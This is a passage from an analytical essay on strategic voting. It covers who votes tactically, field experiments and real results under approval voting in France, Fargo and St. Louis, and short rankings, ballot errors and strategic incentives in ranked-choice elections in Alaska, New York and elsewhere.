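If some groups strategise better than others, a voting method that rewards strategy gives them more influence. Eggers and Vivyan measured the difference by subtracting the rate of useful insincere votes among people with no reason to cast one from the rate among people who had a reason:

| Group | Strategic responsiveness (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Under 30 | 28 |
| 30 to 59 | 36 |
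| 60 and over | 38 |
| Lowest third by income | 33 |
| Middle third | 34 |
| Highest third | 40 |

Education made little difference. Women were slightly more responsive than men, and Labour supporters were slightly more responsive than Conservative supporters. The gaps by age and income remained when Eggers and Vivyan compared people with similar tactical incentives, so they can't be explained by older and richer voters living in closer constituencies. The age gap was fairly stable over the three elections, while the income gap varied. In Canada, richer voters also tend to vote more strategically, and so do better-educated ones, according to the Munk School's summary (2021) of a study by Peter Loewen and colleagues.

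The British age and income gaps in wasted votes are small next to the gaps in turnout. Only about a third of voters have a reason to desert their favourite, so the young waste about 33 more votes per thousand voters than the old, and the poor about 23 more than the rich. In 2015, the abstention rate was about 34 percentage points higher among the young than the old, and about 14 points higher among the poor than the rich. But the groups that waste more votes also vote less, so the two disadvantages add up.

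In 2008, Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees defended strategic voting against the charge that it is unfair. They accepted that unequal knowledge could be a problem, but thought democracy benefits when people study the system and other citizens' views to vote more effectively. Eggers and Vivyan reply that some people have less time and money to study polls, and that the influence these people lose has to be weighed against that benefit.

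Whether the age gap is unfair depends on its cause. It shrank considerably when Eggers and Vivyan accounted for people's attitudes to voting for small parties, but not when they accounted for information. Younger voters may therefore be giving up influence knowingly, to express a view or to help a party grow, which is hard to call a lack of skill. If so, better polls would not close the gap, and persuading them to vote for a stronger party now could reduce their influence over later elections. The income gap is more troubling, because neither attitudes nor information explained it, and there is no good evidence that poorer voters chose to have less influence.

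Eggers and Vivyan conclude that these inequalities strengthen the case for voting methods that reward strategy less often. That argument holds only if the new method reduces skilled voters' advantage in practice. Dellis and Kröger's participants with graduate degrees did better than others under instant-runoff voting, so a change from plurality to ranked ballots might only shift the advantage to different people.

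## Approval ballots in real elections

Approval voting lets a voter support a candidate with a better chance of winning while still voting for her favourite. She benefits from this only if she approves more than one candidate, and how often voters do so varies greatly between electorates. French voters who tried an approval ballot in 2002 approved about three candidates each, while two thirds of voters in the 2025 St. Louis mayoral primary approved just one.

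### A second ballot at French polling stations

In the first round of France's 2002 presidential election, the left-wing candidate Lionel Jospin narrowly missed the runoff, which was between President Jacques Chirac and Jean-Marie Le Pen of the extreme right. That day, Laslier, Van der Straeten and two colleagues ran an approval election beside the official one at six polling stations, five in Orsay, near Paris, and one in the village of Gy-les-Nonains. Baujard and Igersheim (2010) describe that experiment and a similar one they ran at six other stations in 2007 in *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting*.

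The researchers told residents about the experiments in advance. On election day, people who had cast their official vote could then vote at an experimental polling station in the same room or nearby, which had its own booths, envelopes and ballot box. Of the official voters, 77.6 percent took part in 2002 and 61.6 percent in 2007. The rate was highest in the villages, where Baujard and Igersheim suspect social pressure, since neighbours could see who took part. Fewer than 1 percent of participants spoiled their ballots.

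| Candidates approved | 2002 (16 candidates) | 2007 (12 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| One | 11.1% | 26.2% |
| Two | 22.0% | 32.2% |
| Three | 30.3% | 23.9% |
| Four or more | 35.2% | 13.5% |
| Average | 3.15 | 2.23 |

Many of the single approvals in 2007 went to Nicolas Sarkozy, the only candidate of the traditional right. His supporters approved 1.33 other candidates on average, the fewest for any candidate. They had no similar candidate to add, whereas a left-wing voter had seven to choose from. The ballot had also changed in ways that may have affected how many candidates people approved. Participants in 2007 circled names instead of marking crosses, and they graded the candidates on the same sheet.

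### From twelve polling stations to France

The order of the candidates changed considerably. The last column gives the researchers' estimates of the share of voters who would have approved each candidate if the whole country had taken part:

| Year | Candidate | Official first round (%) | Approvals, estimated for France (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Chirac | 19.9 | 36.7 |
| 2002 | Le Pen | 16.9 | 25.1 |
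| 2002 | Jospin | 16.2 | 32.9 |
| 2002 | Bayrou | 6.8 | 27.1 |
| 2007 | Sarkozy | 31.2 | 35.9 |
| 2007 | Royal | 25.9 | 41.6 |
| 2007 | Bayrou | 18.8 | 42.8 |
| 2007 | Le Pen | 10.4 | 13.9 |

In estimated approval, Le Pen fell from second place to fourth in 2002, and François Bayrou, a centrist, rose from third to first in 2007. Some small parties gained even more. Dominique Voynet, the Green candidate in 2007, won 1.6 percent of official votes and an estimated 16.6 percent approval.

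The raw ballots needed correcting because the participants were not typical of France. Few of Le Pen's voters agreed to take part in 2002, and in 2007 Bayrou's official vote was higher in all three towns than in the country as a whole. The researchers therefore estimated how approvals turn into official votes. They gave each candidate c a number λ(c), which they call a lever. If a voter approves several candidates, then

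chance that she officially voted for c = λ(c) ÷ the sum of λ for everyone she approved.

In Gy, the levers were 1 for Chirac, 0.5 for Bayrou and 0.4 for Alain Madelin, a free-market conservative. Someone who approved only these three would have had a 53 percent chance of voting for Chirac, 26 percent for Bayrou and 21 percent for Madelin. The researchers could use this link between the two kinds of ballot to estimate national approvals from the national vote.

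The levers for 2007 are harder to believe. Sarkozy's was 1 and Bayrou's 0.00465, which implies that only about three of the 588 participants who approved both men voted for Bayrou. Bayrou's estimated lead over Ségolène Royal, the candidate of the traditional left, is only 1.2 points and depends partly on numbers like these. He also had the most approvals in the uncorrected totals, despite coming second in each of the three towns. However, those towns favoured him to begin with. Baujard and Igersheim's conclusion that he would have won the presidency under approval voting is therefore too strong.

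That claim is also too strong because the approval ballots could not elect anyone. Nearly half of those who approved Sarkozy also approved Bayrou, as did nearly half of those who approved Royal. In a binding election with Bayrou in the lead, anyone who preferred one of his rivals would have had a reason not to approve him. Voters whose favourites had no chance might have had a reason to add a front-runner they could accept. The parties would also have campaigned differently. The experiment shows whom people were willing to approve when their ballots didn't count, but it doesn't forecast the result of a binding approval election.

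Researchers have since repeated the exercise. Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues (2022) report on an experiment from the 2012 election in *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?*. In *Retelling the Story of the 2017 French Presidential Election*, Baujard uses approval ballots to describe public opinion and finds signs that voters saw weaker barriers between political camps, including between traditional and populist parties. Using the ballots this way requires no assumption about how people would vote if the ballots counted.

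### When the ballots count

Professional societies used approval voting to choose their officers before any American city adopted it. Regenwetter, Ho and Tsetlin (2007), in *Sophisticated Approval Voting, Ignorance Priors, and Plurality Heuristics*, analysed seven real approval elections to test whether voters treated the ballot as a plurality ballot. They distinguished voters who do this sincerely, approving only their favourite, from those who do it strategically, following the top-two rule and approving only the front-runner they prefer.

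Anonymous ballots don't show who anyone's favourite is, but the sincere and strategic rules would leave different patterns. If everyone who approved a single candidate followed the strategic rule, no ballot would approve only a trailing candidate. Regenwetter and colleagues fitted statistical models in which voters' liking for each candidate varies at random around an average, and checked their key findings with an internet experiment. A substantial number of voters approved only one candidate, and they did so sincerely. According to the models, sincere voting would have put the candidates in the same order under plurality, approval and Borda in all seven elections. The number of candidates people approved therefore probably made little difference to who won.

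Fargo, North Dakota, was the first American city to adopt approval voting. MPR News (2026) traces the change to a 2016 election in which two city commissioners won with 15 and 16 percent of the vote. More than 63 percent of Fargo's voters later backed the new method. St. Louis, Missouri, uses approval voting in nonpartisan primaries that send two candidates to a general election.

The approval.vote website compiles results from approval-voting elections. It covers three Fargo races in *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2020), *Fargo, ND Mayor* (2022) and *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2024), and St. Louis in *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025), *St. Louis, MO Comptroller* (2025) and *St. Louis, MO Alderman* (2025). The 2021 figures come from St. Louis Magazine's *Tishaura Jones and Cara Spencer are moving on*.

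| Race | Places to fill | Named candidates | Ballots | Approvals per ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fargo commission, 2020 | 2 | 7 | 18,805 | 2.28 |
| Fargo mayor, 2022 | 1 | 7 | 15,090 | 1.59 |
| Fargo commission, 2024 | 2 | 7 | 14,781 | 2.21 |
| St. Louis mayor, 2021 primary | 2 | 4 | 44,538 | 1.56 |
| St. Louis mayor, 2025 primary | 2 | 4 | 34,945 | 1.40 |
| St. Louis comptroller, 2025 primary | 2 | 3 | 33,667 | 1.23 |
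| St. Louis Ward 11, 2025 primary | 2 | 3 | 1,152 | 1.13 |

The Fargo figures may be unreliable. Institute H21's *Approval voting in Fargo* (2024) found that the authorities had failed to publish the 2020 and 2022 results correctly and that wrong estimates had spread widely. The St. Louis mayoral figures for 2025 are more reliable because approval.vote computed them from cast vote records, which list the marks on every anonymous ballot. These figures also match the candidate totals in Ballotpedia's *Mayoral election in St. Louis, Missouri, 2025 (March 4 top two primary)*.

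Voters in Fargo's 2022 commission race approved an average of 2.90 candidates each, according to *Fargo's Second Approval Voting Election Runs Smoothly*, published by the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for approval voting. That average is less generous than it looks, because voters were filling two seats and could already cast two votes under the old rules.

An average below two also implies some bullet voting, or approving only one candidate. If nobody leaves the race blank and the average is m, the share of bullet voters is at least 2 − m. That share was at least 41 percent in Fargo's mayoral race, 77 percent in the race for comptroller and 87 percent in Ward 11. Ballot records for the 2025 mayoral primary give the exact distribution: 67.2 percent approved one candidate, 26.1 percent two, 6.3 percent three and 0.4 percent all four.

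Approval voting is no longer legal in Fargo. The legislature tried to ban it in 2023, but the governor vetoed the bill and the Senate did not override the veto. In December 2024, the North Dakota Attorney General's *Fargo's Home Rule Charter and Ordinance Regarding Its Approval Voting Election Procedure* (2024) concluded that the city's ordinance took precedence over state ballot law. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly then passed *House Bill No. 1297* (2025), which prohibits approval and ranked-choice voting for every local, state and federal office and voids any conflicting city ordinance. The governor signed it on April 16, 2025, according to the campaign group Reform Fargo. The bill's sponsor argued that approval voting favours "vanilla" candidates who avoid firm positions, the Marshall Independent reported in *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo's unusual voting system* (2025).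 Fargo went back to traditional voting on June 9, 2026, when it elected the mayor and two commissioners. Nelson's *June 9 City of Fargo election results are certified* (2026) names the winners. In St. Louis, approval voting was still the legal method for city primaries at the 2025 mayoral election.

### Approving times for a meeting

The scheduling website Doodle runs many thousands of polls a month that closely resemble approval elections. An organiser lists possible times for a meeting, and each participant marks as many as she likes. In an open poll she sees the names and answers of everyone who has already replied, and in a hidden poll she sees neither. In *Strategic Voting Behavior in Doodle Polls*, Zou, Meir and Parkes (2015) compared 345,297 open polls with 7,390 hidden ones, all created by US users between July and September 2011.

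People approved 53 percent of the proposed times in open polls and 39 percent in hidden polls. To see which times got the extra approvals, Zou and colleagues examined the eleventh person's answers, grouping the times by how many of the first ten people had approved them. The eleventh person was more likely in open polls than in hidden ones to approve times that were already very popular and times that hardly anyone had approved. For times with four or five approvals, the kind of poll made no clear difference.

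Approving a popular time makes sense for people who want the meeting to suit others or want to meet as many of them as possible. Approving an unpopular time is harder to explain. Zou and colleagues suggest that people want to look flexible, and can do so safely by offering a time that has almost no chance of winning. The same people seem to approve both popular and unpopular times. Among those who approved a time that all ten earlier respondents had approved, the chance of also approving a time with only one approval was 20 percent in open polls and 9 percent in hidden ones. For a time with five approvals, it was 51 percent in open polls and 66 percent in hidden ones.

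Zou and colleagues also simulated open polls in which everyone followed Laslier's leader rule. They rejected the rule because the simulation produced additional approvals for moderately popular times too, which did not happen in the real polls. However, they had to fill in most of the participants' preferences at random, which may partly explain the mismatch. Their own model, in which people approve second-best times that are either very popular or very unpopular, reproduces the real pattern, but they designed it after seeing the data.

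The comparison is valid only if people use open and hidden polls for similar events. Only about 2 percent of the polls were hidden, and organisers who hide the answers may be planning a different kind of meeting. The pattern still held when the researchers compared polls of the same size. In a secret ballot nobody can see who is being flexible, so the motive to appear flexible should disappear. Opinion polls can still influence voters by showing how many others approve a candidate.

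### What a single approval can mean

A St. Louis voter who approved only Cara Spencer, the winner of the 2025 primary, could have had any of several reasons, and her ballot would look the same for each. She may have liked nobody else, or known nothing about the other three candidates. She may have found one of them acceptable but feared that a second approval would help that candidate overtake Spencer. Or she may have marked one name out of habit.

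Fear of hurting Spencer seems a weak explanation for approving her alone, at least in hindsight. She had 23,826 approvals, while the next two candidates, Tishaura Jones and Michael Butler, had 11,612 and 8,701. The top two advanced to the general election, so Spencer was safe and the contest was for second place. Electorama, a website that recounts elections under different methods, lists 14,588 ballots that approved only Spencer. These voters had no say in who would face her. If a fifth of them had also approved Butler, he would have advanced instead of Jones. Some may have been happy with Jones as the opponent, and others may not have known how far ahead Spencer was.

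If habit keeps people from approving more candidates, approvals per ballot should rise as they get used to the method, but there is little sign of that. In the St. Louis mayoral primary, the average fell from 1.56 in 2021 to 1.40 in 2025, although three of the four candidates were the same. In Fargo's commission races, which had seven named candidates in both 2020 and 2024, it fell from 2.28 to 2.21. Two pairs of elections are too few to rule out habit, especially as the campaigns differed. Misunderstanding may also play a part. In the French questionnaire of 2007, 14 percent of respondents said that the principle of approval voting was mostly or entirely unclear to them.

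Grades can help distinguish between some of these explanations. Participants in the 2007 French experiment also gave each candidate 2, 1 or 0 points, and the researchers expected 1 to mean "acceptable". Among people who did not approve Sarkozy, 73 percent gave him 0 and 21 percent gave him 1. For Bayrou, the corresponding figures were 53 and 42 percent. This suggests that people who did not approve Sarkozy were usually rejecting him, while those who did not approve Bayrou often were not.

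Baujard and Igersheim count 5,231 cases in which people withheld approval from a candidate with the middle grade and 2,095 in which they gave it. They describe these as ballots, but only 2,813 ballots were valid, and the numbers closely match the total of middle grades implied by their other figures. If they are counting grades, people approved about 29 percent of the candidates they considered merely acceptable. Someone who approves one candidate and gives three others a 1 is withholding some support, whether from strategy, habit or a high standard for approval. If they give everyone else a 0 instead, they either reject those candidates or don't know them, and the French data can't show which because the researchers counted a missing grade as 0.

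A better survey would offer "don't know" as a separate answer and ask voters which candidates they expect to be close. A voter who leaves out an acceptable candidate only when that candidate threatens her favourite is probably protecting the favourite. Cast vote records could help identify people who mark one name out of habit, provided the records keep together all the races that one person voted in. Someone who marks a single name in every race, however many candidates there are, seems to be voting out of habit, while someone who does so only for mayor probably has a strong favourite. A city could also remind a random half of its voters that they may approve several candidates. If those voters approved more candidates than the other half did, habit or misunderstanding must explain some of the single marks.

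### Niemi against Brams and Fishburn

These data bear on the 1980s dispute over whether approval voting encourages sincere or strategic voting. Brams and Fishburn proved that a voter who sorts the candidates into at most three levels of preference never gains by voting insincerely. If she has only two levels, acceptable and unacceptable, her only sensible ballot approves every acceptable candidate, whatever the polls show. Niemi's complaint that approval voting invites strategy applies to voters with three or more levels, who must decide whether to approve the candidates in the middle.

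Niemi was right that such voters are common. The French participants gave the middle grade about 2.6 times per ballot, although having only three grades encourages people to use all of them. A candidate's standing may also have affected whether people approved a candidate they had given the middle grade. By a rough calculation from Baujard and Igersheim's percentages, people approved about 39 percent of the middle grades they gave to Sarkozy, Royal or Bayrou, but only 7 to 36 percent of those they gave to each of the other candidates. This could be strategy, or people may have been more comfortable approving someone they knew.

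In the binding elections, though, most people seem not to have voted strategically. Regenwetter and colleagues found sincere votes for a single favourite, and the St. Louis voters who marked only Spencer gained no strategic advantage from it. These results support Brams and Fishburn on honesty, although nobody has measured the preferences of St. Louis voters directly. The results give less support to their hope that voters would mark all the candidates they find acceptable, since two thirds of the St. Louis ballots contained no more information than a plurality vote.

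But a voter gives up little by approving only one candidate if that candidate is a front-runner, and most of the single approvals went to front-runners. Only 6 percent of St. Louis voters approved Butler alone or Andrew Jones, the fourth candidate, alone. More than 80 percent of the people who approved either man also approved somebody else, most often Spencer. Some of them were presumably Spencer supporters adding a second name, but others liked Butler or Andrew Jones best. On a plurality ballot, those voters would have had to choose between their favorite and a candidate with a better chance of winning.

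## Ranked ballots in real elections

A ranked ballot contains more information than an approval ballot because it puts candidates in order. If a voter in Alaska honestly ranks Nick Begich first, Sarah Palin second and Mary Peltola third, her ballot shows which of any two she would rather elect. It doesn't show how strongly she prefers one to another, or whether her ranking is honest. If she ranks only Begich, it also doesn't show whether she has a second choice.

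Voters depart from a full and honest ranking in four ways: they rank only one candidate, rank a few and stop, mark the ballot in a way the rules don't allow, or rank candidates in an order that doesn't match their preferences. Researchers can count the first three wherever an election office publishes its cast vote records. An insincere ranking looks the same as a sincere one on the ballot, so researchers have to estimate insincerity from surveys and models.

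### When a ballot runs out

In August 2022, Alaska used instant-runoff voting for the first time, in a special election for its only seat in the US House of Representatives. Begich and Palin were Republicans and Peltola a Democrat. Graham-Squire and McCune (2022), in *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House*, sorted the ballots by type, leaving out write-in candidates:

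| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |

Nobody had a majority, and Begich was last, so officials eliminated him. Of his ballots, 27,053 passed to Palin and 15,467 to Peltola. The other 11,290 were exhausted, meaning they ranked neither remaining candidate. Peltola won by 91,266 to 86,026, with 51.5 percent of the ballots still in the count and 48.4 percent of all the ballots in the table.

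Altogether, 56,309 people, or 30 percent, ranked only one of the three. FairVote, which campaigns for ranked ballots, put the figure at 27 percent in *73% of Alaska Voters Ranked Multiple Candidates in Special U.S. House Election* (2022). The difference probably comes from write-in candidates. Only a fifth of the single-candidate ballots were exhausted, because the rest were for Palin or Peltola, who reached the final round.

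Palin lost by 5,240 votes, fewer than the number of exhausted ballots. She would have needed about 73 percent of those ballots to overtake Peltola. Among Begich supporters who named a second choice, 64 percent named Palin. If the exhausted ballots had split the same way, Peltola would still have won by about 2,200 votes. So short rankings probably didn't cause Palin's loss, unless the voters who left the second choice blank favored her much more than those who filled it in.

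Exhausted ballots may have mattered more in the 2026 race for the same seat. Begich, by then the incumbent, led the independent Bill Hill by 47.5 to 41.7 percent on first choices and beat him by 51.35 to 48.65 in the final round. Huang (2026), in *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections*, an analysis for FairVote, reports that 45 percent of the ballots for the Democrat Eric Hafner passed to Hill and 6 percent to Begich, which leaves 49 percent that counted for neither. For the Libertarian Jim McDermott, the figures were 34 and 29 percent, which leaves 37. A rough calculation from these percentages suggests that about 5 percent of all ballots were exhausted by the final round. If they had split between Hill and Begich in the same proportions as the ballots that did transfer from each candidate, the two would have finished almost level.

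### Why people stop at one name

In instant-runoff voting, ranking a second candidate can never hurt a voter's favourite, because officials look at the second choice only after the favourite is eliminated. In approval voting, a second approval can help another candidate beat the favourite, so a voter may have a strategic reason to mark only one. An instant-runoff voter may still leave her second choice blank because she expects the count never to reach it, knows too little about the other candidates, or dislikes them all equally.

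The 2026 race for governor of Alaska had three Republicans, Bernadette Wilson, Treg Taylor and Dave Bronson, and one Democrat, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins. If many Republicans ranked only one candidate, their ballots could drop out of the count when that candidate was eliminated, while ballots for Kreiss-Tomkins stayed in. In September, Ruskin and Early (2026) warned in *A lot of Alaskans are 'bullet voters.'* that few Alaskans were using their rankings and that this could be a problem for the Republicans. A month later, National Journal's *Alaska ballot disagreement scrambles GOP chances* (2026) described a party split over whether to embrace ranking at all. In November 2022, though, about two thirds of voters ranked more than one candidate in each statewide race, according to FairVote's *Analysis from Alaska's RCV elections in November 2022*, which used the state's ballot records.

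In 2026, Taylor and Bronson asked their supporters to rank all three Republicans, and the outgoing governor told people to "rank the red". Huang found that more than 67 percent of those who ranked a Republican first also named a second choice, compared with 25 percent of those who ranked Kreiss-Tomkins first. Across both groups, about 46 percent of voters named a second choice, down from 67 percent in the 2022 governor's race.

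Short rankings did not decide the election. Kreiss-Tomkins had 51.0 percent of first choices, so Wilson would have lost even if every other ballot had gone to her. FairVote also ran the elimination rounds, which the state didn't need to do, and he beat Wilson by 57.4 to 42.6 percent. Wilson finished that count with only 38 or 39 percent of all ballots, although 49 percent of voters had ranked someone other than Kreiss-Tomkins first. If he had won with a few points less support, the only reason might have been that some Republican ballots ranked no remaining candidate, as the reporters had warned.

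The gap between 67 and 25 percent is weak evidence that the Republicans' advice worked. Kreiss-Tomkins was a front-runner, so his supporters could expect their second choices not to be counted. He was also the only Democrat, and some of them may not have cared which Republican came next. *Rate of "Bullet Voting" Depends on Candidate Strength, Party Cues*, another FairVote analysis, by Otis and Zawora, also links short rankings with support for front-runners. The 2022 special election fits this pattern, as 21 percent of supporters of Begich, who finished third, ranked nobody else, compared with 31 percent of Peltola's and 36 percent of Palin's.

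Low stakes cannot explain the Hafner supporters, though. Voters who rank an unlikely winner first have the most reason to name a second choice, yet nearly half of Hafner's ballots counted for neither finalist. These voters either didn't know enough about Hill and Begich or didn't mind which of them won, though a few may have ranked McDermott second. Huang cites a poll in which Alaskans who ranked one candidate said they liked only that candidate, but the poll comes from a group that campaigns for the system, and people may also say they like only one candidate when they have never looked into the others.

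New York City provides better evidence on voter ignorance. American University's *Does Ranked Choice Voting Work for Local Elections?* describes a study by Jonathan Colner and two colleagues, who surveyed more than 900 residents during the 2021 Democratic primary. Respondents gave their views on 20 local issues and ranked candidates for mayor, comptroller and city council. They tended to rank several candidates for mayor and to choose ones who shared their views, but for the council they ranked fewer and often chose candidates with opposing views.

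The researchers also showed a random subset of participants endorsements from labour unions or an ideological group. Union endorsements led people to rank more candidates, and ideological endorsements helped them find candidates they agreed with. The random assignment makes this good evidence that some people leave lines blank because they lack information, although the participants were answering a survey rather than voting in an election.

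A ballot can also be exhausted even if the voter ranked as many candidates as the rules allow. In New York's 2021 mayoral primary, where the limit was five, about 140,000 ballots were exhausted by the final round, in which Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia by about 7,200 votes. Some of those ballots ranked only one candidate and others ranked five, so apathy or confusion can't explain all of them.

Most supporters of front-runners who rank only a few candidates probably do so because they lose little by it. Not knowing the candidates matters more in contests that get little attention, such as city council races. Indifference likely explains the short rankings of many voters who know the race well and have no second candidate from their own side. The ballots alone don't show how many voters belong in each group.

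### Taking advice from candidates

Candidates have unusual influence over how voters fill in the lower lines of a ballot, because voters often have no firm opinion about their lower rankings. In Maine in 2022, the Republican congressional candidate Bruce Poliquin told supporters either not to rank or to rank him "across your ballot". FairVote's *Voters followed Bruce Poliquin's suggestion for how to rank their ballots* found that 16 percent of all voters ranked him first and left the other lines blank, while another 13 percent ranked only him, on several lines.

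FairVote describes this as voters following instructions, but about the same number had voted only for Poliquin in 2018, when FairVote found no sign that he had given such advice. His advice seems to have changed how his supporters marked the ballot, not how many of them voted for only one candidate. Counting repeated names as mistakes would also have meant treating thousands of people who followed his instructions as confused.

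Palin, too, spoke out against ranking during her 2022 campaign. FairVote's *Results and analysis from Alaska's first RCV election* argues that this probably harmed her. She needed second choices from Begich's supporters, but the arithmetic above suggests that she would still have lost if more of them had ranked a second candidate, unless those extra voters favoured her unusually strongly.

Candidates in New York City's mayoral primaries have tried to form alliances. In 2021, Andrew Yang asked his supporters to rank Kathryn Garcia second, and in 2025 Zohran Mamdani and Brad Lander each asked their supporters to rank the other. This carries little risk for a candidate, because his supporters' second choices count only if he is eliminated. Opponents of Andrew Cuomo also urged voters in 2025 to leave him off their ballots. A voter who ranks Cuomo fifth helps him only if her first four choices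 are eliminated, so the advice makes the most difference when she ranks someone else in his place.

Voters in elections to Australia's House of Representatives must rank every candidate, including any they have never heard of. Parties hand out how-to-vote cards that show a complete order, and copying one is an easy way to complete the ballot for someone who cares only about her first choice. A voter without a card may just number the boxes from top to bottom, which Australians call a donkey vote.

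Either kind of ballot might also be sincere. But Australian officials draw the order of names by lot, so researchers can estimate the number of donkey votes by comparing how well similar candidates do at the top of the paper and further down. Compulsory ranking prevents exhausted ballots, but a voter who doesn't know or care about some candidates may give them numbers that don't reflect a preference, where an American would leave those lines blank.

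### Marks that break the rules

Each number a voter has to write is another chance to make a mistake. *Random errors are not necessarily politically neutral* (2020) looked for repeated and missing numbers on Tasmanian ballots that ranked individual candidates instead of parties in the 2016 Senate election. About 130 ballots skipped the number 7, and roughly as many skipped each of 8 and 9. The paper puts the combined error rate of voters and scanners at roughly half a percent per digit. These figures are too low, because errors in the first six numbers usually made the candidate rankings invalid and kept them out of the published data.

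American voters mostly rank candidates by filling in ovals on a grid, with a row for each candidate and a column for each rank. They can leave a column blank or overvote, which means marking two candidates in the same column. Either can make it unclear what the voter wants. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) gives the example of a voter who ranks Manigo first and Hutchinson third, with nothing in between. She may have meant Hutchinson to be her second choice, or to put him last, below Resnick, whom she didn't rank.

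Election offices differ in how they count ballots with blank ranks or overvotes. Most American offices ignore blank ranks and move the later choices up, according to *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Ballot Truncation* (2023). Alaska stops counting a ballot's rankings at two blank ranks in a row. It also stops at an overvote, according to the Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Results* (2026).

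One Alaskan voter in 2022 ranked Begich first, second and third, and Palin fourth. Under state regulations, officials must count a repeated candidate once, at his highest rank, and disregard the other marks. Horowitz (2026), in *Counting by the Book*, asks whether the second and third ranks then become blank. If they do, the two blanks in a row mean that the ballot stops counting once Begich is eliminated; otherwise it passes to Palin. The published results are consistent with the first reading, but Horowitz considers the second a better interpretation of the law. The difference matters most to voters who repeat their favourite's name, as Poliquin's voters did, and then rank somebody else.

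Horowitz compared the two ways of counting in 115 Alaskan contests and found that they treated 75 ballots differently, across 10 contests, without changing any winner. More ballots than that were mismarked, but most mismarked ballots are counted the same either way. However, in an Oakland school board election in November 2022, officials declared the wrong candidate the winner because they had set up the software wrongly for one type of mismarked ballot.

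Other mistakes leave a valid ballot. Alaska's 2026 Senate race had two Dan Sullivans, the Republican senator and a little-known namesake, Daniel J. Sullivan. In *Preliminary ranked choice voting results in Alaska's 2026 elections*, Huang used a partial count to examine 3,330 ballots that ranked the namesake first. Among these voters, 1,815 had ranked a Republican first for governor, and 952 of those supported neither the senator nor his main opponent, Peltola. Some presumably thought they had voted for the senator. Of the 1,371 who had chosen Kreiss-Tomkins for governor, 818 had their ballots pass to Peltola, and Huang suspects they were casting a protest vote. If they liked Peltola best, their rankings were insincere but harmless, since she won outright with 50.1 percent of first choices (Gooding 2026, *Mary Peltola's Alaska senate election result Is certified*).

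Most voters surveyed say that ranking is easy. Washington DC held its first ranked primary in June 2026, and 78 percent of 542 likely and actual voters told the polling firm SurveyUSA that the ballot was simple to complete. Among those who had already voted, 87 percent called it easy. Griffiths (2026) reports these figures in *SurveyUSA*, an article on a site that campaigns for election reform. Sinclair, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Electoral Innovation and the Alaska System*, report similar results from an academic survey of 700 Alaskan voters before the November 2022 election. Fifty-nine percent said it was very easy to know what to do to take part in the state's elections, 25 percent somewhat easy and 16 percent difficult.

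Such answers don't measure how well people fill in their ballots, because even the Alaskan who ranked Begich three times may have found the ballot very easy. Haughey and Hill (2026), supporters of the method, reply in their essay *The Ranked Choice Voting "Confusion Myth"* that a voter doesn't need to understand the elimination rounds to name a second choice. That is right for someone who fills in the ranks in order. Haughey and Hill also cite research that officials invalidate mail ballots in ordinary elections more often than ballots in ranked ones. But officials can reject a mail ballot because it arrived late or lacks a signature, so the comparison is a poor guide to how often people make ranking mistakes.

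Voters can find a ballot easy to mark and still have trouble deciding how to vote. In a survey experiment during a US Senate election, Simmons and Waterbury (2024) found that ranked ballots seemed to make people less sure how to choose, and that both sincere and strategic voting may have declined. The New Yorkers who ranked council candidates they disagreed with had a similar problem, which their ballots would not have shown.

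Some groups may also find ranked ballots harder than others do. After San Francisco's first ranked election in 2004, people with no more than a high school education, African Americans and Latinos were less likely than others to say that they understood the method. New America's *The Voting Experience* notes that the racial gap had disappeared by the next year's election and attributes this to experience. But these are again people's own reports, and one city's improvement over a single year could have other causes.

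### What an insincere ranking can gain

Supporters of instant-runoff voting have a good argument that voters seldom need to compromise. Eggers and Nowacki (2024) tested it in *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?*, using the preferences of about 220,000 people from 160 election surveys. They calculated how much each person could expect to gain by casting the best possible ballot instead of the sincere one. They did this for plurality and for instant-runoff voting, varying how precisely voters could foresee the result and how many of the others were voting strategically.

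The voter in the first section, who valued A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0, shows why the two methods differ. Under plurality, she gained 0.0042 by voting for B instead of A, who was trailing. Under instant-runoff voting, if she ranks A, B, C and A is eliminated, her ballot transfers to B. Ranking B first changes the result only if A and B are nearly tied for the place against C in the final round, and it helps her only if B would do enough better against C than A would.

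Suppose the chance that her ballot decides whether A or B survives is 1 in 10,000. If B survives, he beats C 60 percent of the time, which is worth 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 to her. If A survives, he beats C 30 percent of the time, which is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. She gains 0.6 ten-thousandths by ranking B first, compared with 42 ten-thousandths under plurality. If A's chance against C were above 36 percent, she would do better to rank sincerely.

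In the surveys, the gap was smaller than in this invented example but still large. When voters had fairly precise expectations and few others voted strategically, the average gain from voting strategically was about five times higher under plurality than under instant-runoff voting. The ratio was even larger when voters were less certain or more of the others voted strategically.

Eggers and Nowacki found that when voters could foresee the result precisely and everyone else ranked sincerely, a larger share of people, on average, could gain from an insincere ballot under instant-runoff voting than under plurality. But each stood to gain less, and most of these opportunities disappeared once voters were less certain or others became strategic too. The study measures only what people could gain, and in laboratory experiments many participants gave insincere rankings even when the sincere one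 was best.

Alaska's special election shows that voters can have a real opportunity to gain by voting strategically. Begich was the Condorcet winner and would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 votes to 79,451, but he was eliminated first and Peltola won. Most of Palin's supporters who named a second choice, 34,049 people, ranked Begich above Peltola, the candidate they liked least. If only 2,582 of them had ranked Begich first, Palin would have been eliminated instead and Begich would have won.

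To see this in advance, they would have needed to know that Peltola would beat Palin but lose to Begich, and that the two Republicans were within a few thousand votes of each other. Such elections also seem to be rare. Graham-Squire and McCune knew of only one other American ranked election in which the Condorcet winner lost, held in Burlington, Vermont, in 2009.

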